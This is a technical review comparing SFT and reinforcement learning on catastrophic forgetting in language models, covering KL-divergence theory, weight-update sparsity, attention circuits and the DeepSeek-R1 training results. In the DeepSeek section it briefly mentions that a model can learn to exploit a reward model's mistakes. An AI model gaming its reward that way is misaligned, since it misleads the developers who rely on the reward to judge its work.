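Another test of the law is to penalize new-task divergence during training, which should prevent forgetting if divergence causes it. Padmanabhan and colleagues added such a penalty when fine-tuning on the news passages, with mixed results. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct's mathematics score fell from 37.2% to 23.9% without the penalty but only to 36.2% with it. For the 7-billion-weight model, the score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it. OpenAI's stronger penalty on InstructGPT also did not restore all the lost scores.

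A single divergence figure also can't show which skills a model will lose. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each instruct model with its base version and found that the skills post-training had improved most (instruction following, mathematics and coding) generally fell most in later fine-tuning. Post-training had raised the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's mathematics score from 27.4% to 49.9%, and fine-tuning on the news passages erased the whole gain. Its score on BBH, a set of mixed reasoning problems, had risen only 4 points in post-training and fell by 1.4 points in fine-tuning.

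Across seven tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss from fine-tuning was 0.83 to 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, post-training had lowered the BBH score from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning raised it to 53.9%. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its base version.

The correlations probably exaggerate the pattern, because the instruct model's score is used to calculate both the gain and the loss. If that score is too high by chance, both will look larger. The three vulnerable skills also require free-form answers, the format in which Joshi and colleagues saw the biggest losses. If the pattern is real, it limits what experiments on instruct models can show about forgetting in general, since much of the forgetting they measure may be the loss of habits that post-training added.

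### Weights that seem not to change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) suggest another possible explanation for RL's advantage. RL may preserve old abilities by updating far fewer weights than SFT does. They compared the weights of released models before and after each stage of training. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by RL from the base model, kept 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps.

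Their broad RL category includes DPO, whose answer pairs may come from other models. This helped them separate the effect of the training method from that of the data source. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. How many weights change therefore depends largely on whether the model trains on text close to what it would write itself.

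Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights to rounding. Models often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When they repeated their training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the weights no longer stayed unchanged. So leaving most weights unchanged can't be what protects old skills in their experiments.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains how this happens. In bfloat16, an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. Adam, the usual optimizer, typically changes a weight by about the learning rate at each step. The learning rate in the paper's RL runs was 0.000003, so a weight of 0.02 would need about 26 such steps in the same direction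 before its 16-bit value changed.

They measured this in five instruct models trained with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, but about 99% kept the same 16-bit value. Training software commonly also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value. SFT's higher learning rates change more of the 16-bit values. In Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment, for instance, the SFT rate was fifty times the RL rate.

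Rounding may only partly explain why RL leaves so many weights unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted unchanged weights again, using a threshold that adjusts to the size of each weight. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Raising the RL learning rate changed most of the weights that had stayed the same, as expected if rounding had hidden smaller updates. But they argue that RL must also favor some weights over others, because the 32-bit copy of the weights should let small updates accumulate.

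As evidence, they compared five RL runs that started from the same distilled reasoning model but used different data and algorithms. Between pairs of runs, 55% to 60% of the weights in one layer that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. RL also tended to avoid changing what they call principal weights, which contribute most to the strongest directions in each weight matrix, while SFT tended to change them. This could make RL less disruptive, but the evidence is about which weights change and doesn't establish that changing principal weights causes forgetting.

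Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) found in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* that rounding also slows RL down. A higher learning rate restored the speed but increased the KL divergence from the reference model. They got the same speed with less divergence by rounding up or down at random, so that an update a quarter the size of the gap between two representable values takes effect about a quarter of the time.

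### How far the weights move

Training can change nearly all of a model's weights slightly or a few of them a lot, so the size of the changes is a separate question from how many weights change. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with SFT and with RL at the same learning rate and on the same amount of data. SFT moved the weights much further in every layer. One possible reason is that SFT pushes repeatedly toward fixed answers, while RL updates vary more from batch to batch and partly cancel out.

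Larger weight changes didn't mean more learning. Undoing a random half of the weight changes after training lowered the RL model's average score on six reasoning tests from 35.5% to 29.9%, but lowered the SFT model's only from 29.3% to 28.4%. Much of the weight change from SFT was apparently unnecessary for the new skill.

Yuan and colleagues use this to explain why SFT after RL can destroy what RL taught. They hypothesize that SFT's large changes overwrite RL's smaller ones, and that the reverse would happen if RL made the larger changes. This is plausible, but a difference in size doesn't show that the large changes fall where they do harm. In the small network, no weight measure explained more than 58% of the variation in forgetting, which counts against relying on size in general. In one pair of Harmon and colleagues' released models, the model whose weights had moved less also forgot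 more.

### Damage to attention heads

Weight changes of the same size can have very different effects, depending on what the weights do. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) therefore looks at circuits, the groups of components that a model uses for a particular task. The study covers only attention heads, which let a model use information from earlier tokens. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on science questions.

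To find a circuit, the researchers took pairs of chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as which letter marked the correct answer. They ran the model on the first question while replacing some heads' outputs with those from the second:

$$\tilde a_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{first}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{second}}$$

Here a_h is the output of head h, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of that output to replace. An optimizer searched for values of m that made the model give the second question's answer while replacing as few heads as possible. The selected heads form the circuit.

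The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, 51.6% of the total. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones, compared with 46% for a random choice of the same size. After RL, it had about 296 heads and included 68% of the originals, compared with 51% for a random choice. The SFT circuit therefore overlaps with the original only slightly more than chance. Part of the mismatch may come from the search, which might not select exactly the same heads twice even in an unchanged model.

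The RL model forgot less than the SFT model even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger. The researchers conclude that output divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting and that preserved circuits may explain it better. They measured divergence on the old tasks, but the law concerns divergence on the new task, so the result doesn't directly contradict it. The result is also consistent with the bound on old-task losses, which allows a model to change its outputs without getting worse.

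According to the paper, the RL stage started from the SFT model, so the experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. The circuits also come from chemistry questions, which are part of the new task. A change in the heads a model uses for chemistry doesn't directly explain why it gets worse at following instructions or writing code.

A stronger test would be to find the heads that a model uses for an old skill, restore their original behavior after SFT and check whether the skill returns. Palit and colleagues did something similar for facts when they removed one direction from each weight change and recovered most of the missing answers. The circuits study doesn't include a repair like this, so its evidence that damaged heads cause forgetting is only correlational, and it comes from one model and one new task.

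## Why would learning from a model's own outputs preserve more?

Most tasks have many correct answers, and a model can become more accurate without changing which of them it prefers. RL tends to work this way because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. SFT on a teacher's text also moves the model toward the teacher's preferences, which may be unrelated to correctness. Researchers have built several mathematical explanations on this idea, and have also removed parts of RL one at a time to find which one protects old skills.

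### An example with four answers

Suppose a model can give four answers to a prompt. A is wrong, and B, C and D are correct. The table shows two ways the model could learn to always answer correctly.

| Answer | Starting model | After learning its own correct answers | After copying a teacher that always gives D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C (correct) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
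| D (correct) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |

Keeping only the model's own correct answers doubles the probability of each one. The KL divergence from the trained model to the starting model is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Copying the teacher gives a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats, at the same accuracy.

No model that is always right can get below 0.69 nats here. If p is the starting model, S is the set of correct answers and q is any distribution over those answers, then

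$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\ln p(S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big)$$

The first term measures the change needed to give up wrong answers, which every perfect model has to make. The second measures the change in proportions among the correct answers. It is zero for the model that learned from its own answers and 2.30 nats for the one that copied the teacher.

GRPO also stops changing the model once it is always right, but SFT on the teacher's answer keeps changing it until it gives D every time.

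### The lemma and the theorem

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues prove the general version of this example as a lemma. It assumes a finite set of possible answers, a reward of 1 or 0, and a starting model that is sometimes right. Under these assumptions, sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence to that model.

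Their theorem extends this from a single round of filtering to RL. It concerns a model that can represent only a limited family of policies, Π, which they assume is convex. If P* is the set of policies that are always right, then under further conditions RL converges to

$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^{*}\cap\,\Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

This is the policy closest to the starting model π₀ among those in the family that solve the task. The proof treats RL as a repeated cycle:

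1. Take the current model's distribution over answers and keep only the correct ones.
2. Find the policy in the family that best fits the result.
3. Start again from that policy.

The proof in the appendix needs stricter conditions than the theorem in the main text. The family of policies has to be an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class to which neural networks generally don't belong. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that real training may therefore miss the closest solution. They also assume that every policy in the family gives every answer some probability, and that some policy in the family is always right. These two assumptions can't both hold exactly if any answer is wrong, so the theorem can only describe a limit that training approaches.

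The proof also requires each cycle to fit the filtered answers almost perfectly, but ordinary RL takes a small step and then samples again. This changes the result even in the four-answer example. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. An average RL update raises B's score more than C's or D's because the model gives B more often. With unlimited training, the model would end up always answering B, at a divergence of 1.20 nats. This is more than the minimum of 0.69 but much less than the 3.00 nats from copying the teacher. RL can therefore still tend toward nearby solutions when the theorem's exact conclusion doesn't hold.

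### Two directions of divergence

The theorem is about minimizing the divergence from the trained model to the starting model, but the forgetting law that Shenfeld and colleagues propose uses the opposite direction. In the example, neither trained model ever gives answer A, which the starting model gave half the time. The law's divergence is therefore infinite for both, so the law can't predict which of them should forget more.

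The mismatch matters less for models that still make some mistakes. Suppose both trained models give A 1% of the time. One keeps the original proportions among B, C and D, while the other gives D 97% of the time and B and C 1% each. The divergence from the starting model is now 1.61 nats for the first and 3.23 nats for the second.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves the general result. Among all policies with a given success rate, the one that diverges least from the starting model keeps that model's proportions among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. The same policy also minimizes the divergence in the other direction. So for imperfect models, the theorem and the law favor the same solution.

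### A puzzle about old and new modes

Chen and colleagues approach the question from a textbook argument that seems to predict the opposite result. SFT minimizes the KL divergence from an ideal policy to the trained model. This divergence is large if the model misses anything the ideal policy does, so the model should spread out to cover everything. RL with a KL penalty of strength β minimizes the divergence from the trained model to an ideal policy, which in this case is

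$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where r is the reward. This divergence is large only if the model does something the ideal policy wouldn't. The model can keep it fairly small by concentrating on one mode, or cluster of likely outputs, and abandoning the others. By this reasoning, RL should be the method that forgets.

Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.05. With this formula, that multiplies the probability of each correct answer relative to incorrect ones by e²⁰, or about 485 million. In the four-answer example, the ideal policy therefore produces almost only the starting model's own correct answers, in proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

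To see where the textbook argument fails, they replaced the language model with one-dimensional Gaussian distributions (bell curves). The ideal policy had an old mode centered at −3 with 75% of the probability and a new mode centered at 3.5 with the other 25%. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the trained distribution overlapped with each mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped training when the overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9.

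In the first experiment, the trained model was a single bell curve that started near the old mode and had to stretch or move to reach the new mode. Its overlap with the old mode fell by 0.64 with the SFT objective and by 0.70 with the RL objective, as the textbook argument predicts.

Chen and colleagues then gave the model two bell curves, one near the old mode and a smaller one at 0.5, between the old and new modes. This reversed which objective preserved more. The RL objective moved the smaller curve to the new mode and left the other almost unchanged. The SFT objective also moved probability away from the old curve, and the overlap there fell by 0.12. They argue that a real language model is more like the version with two curves because it can already behave in many different ways.

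The reversed result depends on the settings. At a lower learning rate, the SFT objective didn't reach the new mode within 1,000 updates. RL also began to forget when the new mode was 4 to 6 units from the smaller curve instead of 3. The effect of distance is consistent with experiments in which RL forgot more on tasks that were less familiar to the model.

### Whether the target includes the old behavior

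Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn the picture with two curves into theorems. Their model gives weight b to the old mode and 1 − b to the new one. If the modes don't overlap and the model already has the right shape for each, the SFT loss on new data alone amounts to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_b) = \ln\frac{1}{1-b}$$

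At b = 0.75 this is 1.39 nats, and it reaches zero only when b is zero. Any probability left on the old mode can't be used to predict the new data, so SFT removes the old behavior completely if training continues for long enough, even though the model could represent both modes perfectly.

For RL, they assume a target that keeps a share a of the old behavior. The loss is then lowest at b = a, so the old mode survives. Its shape also stays nearly fixed if the two modes are far apart, because the gradient that would change it shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the modes in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 6.

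The comparison heavily favors RL because its target contains the old behavior, while the SFT data do not. If the SFT data included some old examples, the model would keep the old mode in the same proportion. RL would also abandon the old mode if its target contained only the new behavior. The theorems therefore show that a target containing the old behavior protects it, not that RL's direction of divergence is enough to protect it.

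It is uncertain whether real RL has such a target. The formula for the ideal policy keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among good answers to the new task's prompts. But old skills mostly involve other prompts, and Luo and colleagues point out that GRPO's KL penalty covers only inputs from the current task. The example of bell curves on a line has no prompts, so it can't explain why a model trained on chemistry would still write good code.

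The theorems also describe average updates. When the old mode has only 1% of the probability, a batch of 64 samples has about a 53% chance of containing none from it, and the update then uses only samples of the new behavior.

### Correcting a few steps or copying all of them

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, attribute the difference to how many reasoning steps each kind of training changes. Their theory compares SFT with self-distillation, the family of methods that includes Shenfeld and colleagues' SDFT.

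They represent reasoning as a walk through a network of states. States that are easy to reach from one another, such as rearrangements of the same equation, form a cluster. Moving between clusters takes an insight that the starting model rarely produces. SFT trains the model to copy every step of a correct path, including routine steps where other choices would have worked just as well. In self-distillation, the teacher gets a hint that lists only the moves between clusters, so training changes the model's choices only at those points.

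Uemura and Suzuki prove that self-distillation learns each task without making the correct moves of earlier tasks less likely. SFT, by contrast, overwrites old paths wherever a new task takes a different routine step from the same state. For example, if an old task has ten equally likely correct paths and the new task conflicts with six of them, enough SFT on the new task reduces the model's success rate on the old one to at most about 40% of what it was.

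Copying every step has a benefit too. It can correct routine mistakes left over from pretraining, which self-distillation leaves in place.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that related tasks can conflict only over routine steps, never over the moves between clusters. Self-distillation changes only those moves, so the assumption rules out conflicts wherever self-distillation could cause damage. But real tasks can require different insights from the same starting point. SDFT also gives its teacher a whole example answer instead of a short list of key steps, so its corrections may be less selective than the theory assumes.

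The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B, apparently the instruct model, on algebra and then on probability. It kept its algebra skills with self-distillation but lost some with SFT, and self-distillation changed the model much less at states without a hint. However, they built each hint to change the teacher at only one mistaken step, and they capped the size of that change. The experiment shows that selective corrections can preserve a skill, but not how much of the benefit came from selectivity and how much from training on the model's own text.

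### On-policy data and negative examples

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and trains against the wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |
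| Other models | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

SimPO trains a model to give a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one, and here both answers came from other models. SimPO behaved like SFT, while the two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, behaved like each other. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as SimPO and SFT with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters more than whether wrong ones are included.

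The similarity between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce is not very surprising, because making correct answers more likely also makes wrong ones less likely, since probabilities have to add up to 1. When the answers come from the current model, subtracting the average reward makes updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction. The wrong answers in SimPO were another model's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model learned from a fixed collection of its own mistakes.

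### Training without the KL penalty

In most cases, the KL penalty in GRPO does not seem to be what protects old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting without it. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty of 0.05 and with none, and found similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting in most cases. The penalty affected the trade-off only for the Llama instruct models trained on instruction following.

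Lai and colleagues also removed the penalty when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven image tasks in a row. Final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 60.0% with the penalty. However, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints.

The model also did worse on some general tests without the penalty. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, the starting model scored 86.6% when it reasoned before answering. After GRPO, the model scored 88.5% with the penalty and 74.2% without it. When it answered directly, the model trained without the penalty scored 87.6%, above the starting model's 82.2%. Removing the penalty may therefore have damaged how the model reasoned about images more than its ability to recognize objects.

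These results suggest that the penalty helps in some cases but isn't the main reason RL forgets less. They are also a problem for the explanation based on bell curves, because its ideal policy comes from the penalty and the formula for that policy is undefined when β is zero. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem doesn't need a penalty, so it fits these experiments better.

Lai and colleagues also ran GRPO without having the model write out its reasoning before answering. The model finished with an average of 59.4%, so written reasoning doesn't explain the low forgetting either.

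### Training without GRPO's advantage

Chen and colleagues also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that multiplies each update by the answer's reward instead of comparing the answer with others in its group. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is much the same as 1–0 Reinforce. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tests, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Trained on | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
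|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction following | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction following | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

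REINFORCE learned less than GRPO in every row, so some of its low forgetting could reflect less learning. The last row is the best evidence against this. With REINFORCE, the Qwen model gained 11.9 points on Countdown and lost nothing elsewhere, whereas with SFT on the teacher's answers it gained 10.4 points and lost 29.2 elsewhere.

The results for instruction following are less clear. REINFORCE forgot more than GRPO with both models and learned no more. GRPO's comparison between answers may provide some extra protection on this task, as the KL penalty seemed to do for Llama.

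### The explanation from reward variance

Lai and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the size of its updates. They define the forgetting risk of an update g as

$$\mathcal{R}(g) = g^{\top} F g$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix for the old tasks. It measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's predictions on those tasks, so an update has a high risk if it changes weights that the old tasks depend on. Their theorem states that the average risk of an RL update is approximately

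$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})\big] \approx \mathrm{Var}[r]\times \mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}})$$

If a model succeeds with probability s and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is s(1 − s), which peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50% and falls to 0.09 at 90%. RL updates would therefore carry at most a quarter of the risk of SFT updates, and even less on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Lai and colleagues call this implicit regularization because RL limits harmful changes without an explicit penalty.

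Experiments with REINFORCE count against Lai's explanation. The factor s(1 − s), where s is the success rate, appears because the algorithm subtracts the average reward. REINFORCE omits that subtraction, so the same calculation gives a factor of s. At a success rate of 90%, an update would carry ten times the risk, 0.9 instead of 0.09. REINFORCE should therefore lose most of its protection as the model improves, but models trained with it forgot almost nothing in four of the six experiments. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both reject Lai's explanation because of experiments like these.

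The theorem also doesn't fit GRPO, the method Lai and colleagues mainly used, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the variance factor. In the earlier example with one right answer out of four, the reward variance is about 0.19, but the squares of the four advantages average exactly 1. The factor does apply to algorithms that skip this division, such as RLOO. But in Lai's experiments, models trained with RLOO forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO, which suggests that the factor makes little difference.

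Part of the idea may still be right. On a prompt that the model always solves, RL makes no change on average, whichever version of the advantage it uses, while SFT keeps pushing the model toward the supplied answer. But this difference comes from training on the model's own answers, so it supports the on-policy data explanation rather than an alternative to it.

### When a model's own answers go stale

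All of these explanations have difficulty accounting for the results of self-SFT, which trains on the starting model's own correct answers. Chen and colleagues' instruct models often forgot a great deal after self-SFT. According to the lemma, those answers come from the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model, so training on them should cause very little forgetting.

One likely reason is that a few samples represent the whole distribution poorly. If the starting model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.8, a model that memorized that exact answer would have a divergence of 45 nats to the starting model on that prompt. Spreading the probability evenly over five such answers, the most that Self-SFT had for any prompt, would lower this only to 43 nats. The lemma assumes that the model learns the proportions among all correct answers, but repeated training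 on a handful can teach it those particular texts. This may also explain why SFT on the closest labels worked so well in the digit experiment, which had only ten possible answers.

Another reason is that SFT data stay the same while the model changes. *On-Policy Distillation*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that SFT on Qwen3-32B's own outputs made the model worse at following instructions, even though it had nothing new to learn from them. The company attributes this to random variation between batches, which moves the model slightly away from its starting point. The fixed answers are then off-policy, and they become more so as training continues.

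Chen and colleagues tested whether training on fresher answers would reduce forgetting. In their procedure, Iterative-SFT, the current model writes new answers at the start of each pass over the prompts and then trains on the correct ones. They used the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen instruct models, with instruction following and MMLU as the new tasks, and trained until accuracy matched that of SFT on the teacher's answers. Iterative-SFT caused little or no forgetting, while Self-SFT and SFT caused severe forgetting.

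This is useful evidence because Iterative-SFT doesn't use wrong answers, a KL penalty or comparisons within a group. It also shows that the model doesn't have to generate new answers at every update, which reduces the compute needed for training.

The comparison doesn't prove that the freshness of the data is what helps, though. In its first pass, Iterative-SFT uses the same kind of data as Self-SFT. After that, it differs in two ways: its answers come from the updated model, and it never trains on the same sample twice. Drawing new answers from the starting model for each pass would separate these effects, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a test. They also left the Llama models, which had forgotten the most, out of this comparison.

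Strictly on-policy data isn't necessary to limit forgetting. In some experiments, SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused little forgetting, as did carefully tuned SFT on a teacher's answers. On-policy training may protect old skills mainly by making it harder to move the model far from its starting point by accident.

### On-policy text with a distant target

A model trained on its own text can still move far from its starting point, because the text only partly determines each update. In self-distillation, the teacher's probabilities determine how the student's probability for each token changes, so a teacher whose probabilities are very different from the student's can cause large changes.

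*Denser ≠ Better* examines this problem in self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts. The proof about success rates shows that, at the same success rate, the teacher's divergence from the starting model exceeds the minimum by however much the teacher changes the proportions among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. In the version of the four-answer example with 1% mistakes, a teacher that strongly preferred D would add 1.62 nats to the minimum of 1.61. *Denser ≠ Better* reports experiments in which SDPO could speed up learning on the new task but did not prevent forgetting, and could collapse on unfamiliar problems.

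Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan reach a similar conclusion about TTT-Discover, a method that strongly favors the highest-rewarded outputs. In their two-mode setup, TTT-Discover can lose the old mode if its KL penalty is too weak, even though it trains on the model's own samples.

Models that already reason at length can also lose some of that ability. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* reports tests of five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models on competition mathematics. The teacher was the same model given extra information, such as the solution. Self-distillation lowered accuracy by up to 17% of its original value when the models were allowed to reason at length, and the loss grew with the amount of extra information. A teacher given the solution has little need to explore or check its work, so learning from it may make the student explore and check less, even though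 the student still needs to do both.

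## Does reinforcement learning straight from a base model avoid the loss?

If SFT overwrites what a base model knows, developers could skip it and apply RL to the base model directly. This avoids the loss only if RL itself does little damage and the resulting model is good enough that nobody has to add SFT afterwards. In the few experiments that test the idea, RL from the base model did much less damage than SFT on a stronger model's answers, but it still made models worse at some tasks. DeepSeek, which made the best-known model trained this way, went back to using SFT.

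### Why most comparisons don't test this

Most studies that directly compare SFT and RL, including those by Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Lai and colleagues, started from instruct models. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further RL hardly affected instruction following in some small Qwen models, into which DeepSeek had already distilled its own reasoning model. Because all these models had already been through SFT, the results show how much damage RL adds afterward, but not how much a developer would avoid by skipping the earlier SFT.

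A fair comparison of RL and SFT starts both from the same base model. Huan and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B-Base and found that RL preserved instruction following while SFT badly damaged it. RL may not always preserve more, since InstructGPT's RL model lost more of GPT-3's reading comprehension than its SFT model did, although that RL followed a light round of SFT.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it trained by applying GRPO to its largest base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to reason first and then answer. A program checked mathematics answers against known solutions and ran code against tests, and the model earned a separate reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because a model can learn to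 exploit their mistakes.

Training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem brought the score to 86.7%. Its answers also grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

However, R1-Zero's text was hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so it didn't discourage either problem. R1-Zero also did poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

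DeepSeek therefore brought SFT back for its main model, R1. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning (the "cold start"), then applied RL, then ran SFT on a broader mix that included writing, and finished with more RL. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the intermediate models, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

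| Test | R1-Zero (RL only) | Dev1 (cold-start SFT) | Dev2 (then RL) | Dev3 (broader SFT) | R1 (then RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred replies | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
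| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

R1-Zero scored low in the first two rows because it skipped SFT. But it answered 30.3% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, compared with 17.8% for the model trained only on the cold-start examples. RL then brought the cold-start model's score back up to 28.2%. RL on reasoning problems can hardly have taught the model thousands of unrelated facts, so the cold start had probably made them harder to recall without erasing them. By the end of training, R1 matched R1-Zero on SimpleQA and followed instructions far better, but it remained a few points behind on GPQA.

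The table has no column for DeepSeek-V3 Base, so it can't show whether R1-Zero lost anything the base model had. DeepSeek-V3 Base may also have learned from other assistants during pretraining. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that its training data may have included text written by OpenAI's or other companies' models.

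RL also had an alignment tax in this project. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

### RL and SFT on Qwen and Gemma

In a broader comparison, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruct model from Google. They call both "base models", but only the Qwen runs test RL from the base model.

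RL training consisted of 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. A second Qwen run added 5,000 coding problems. SFT used 40,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B, ran for one and a half passes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and stopped after 117 updates. The table shows scores in percent (higher is better) and omits the run with added coding problems.

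| Test | Qwen base | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma instruct | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, coding | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| HEAD-QA, medical exams | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 38.7 |
| MC-TACO, everyday time | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
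| CoQA, questions about a passage | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
| Science questions | 42.2 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval, spotting falsehoods | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest, refusal accuracy | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

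Outside mathematics, SFT lowered Qwen's scores on ten of fourteen tests and Gemma's on all fourteen. RL from the Qwen base model lowered scores on six of the fourteen, each by less than 9 points. RL therefore did far less damage than SFT, but it did not avoid the loss. Qwen's average score on these tests rose by 3.4 points after RL, but by only half a point when CoQA is excluded.

Starting from a base model did not protect instruction following in this experiment. RL lowered the IFEval score of Qwen, the base model, by 6.6 points and that of Gemma, the instruct model, by only 1.2. Huan and colleagues had seen no such loss with the same Qwen model and almost the same problems, so the effect may depend on small differences in training or testing.

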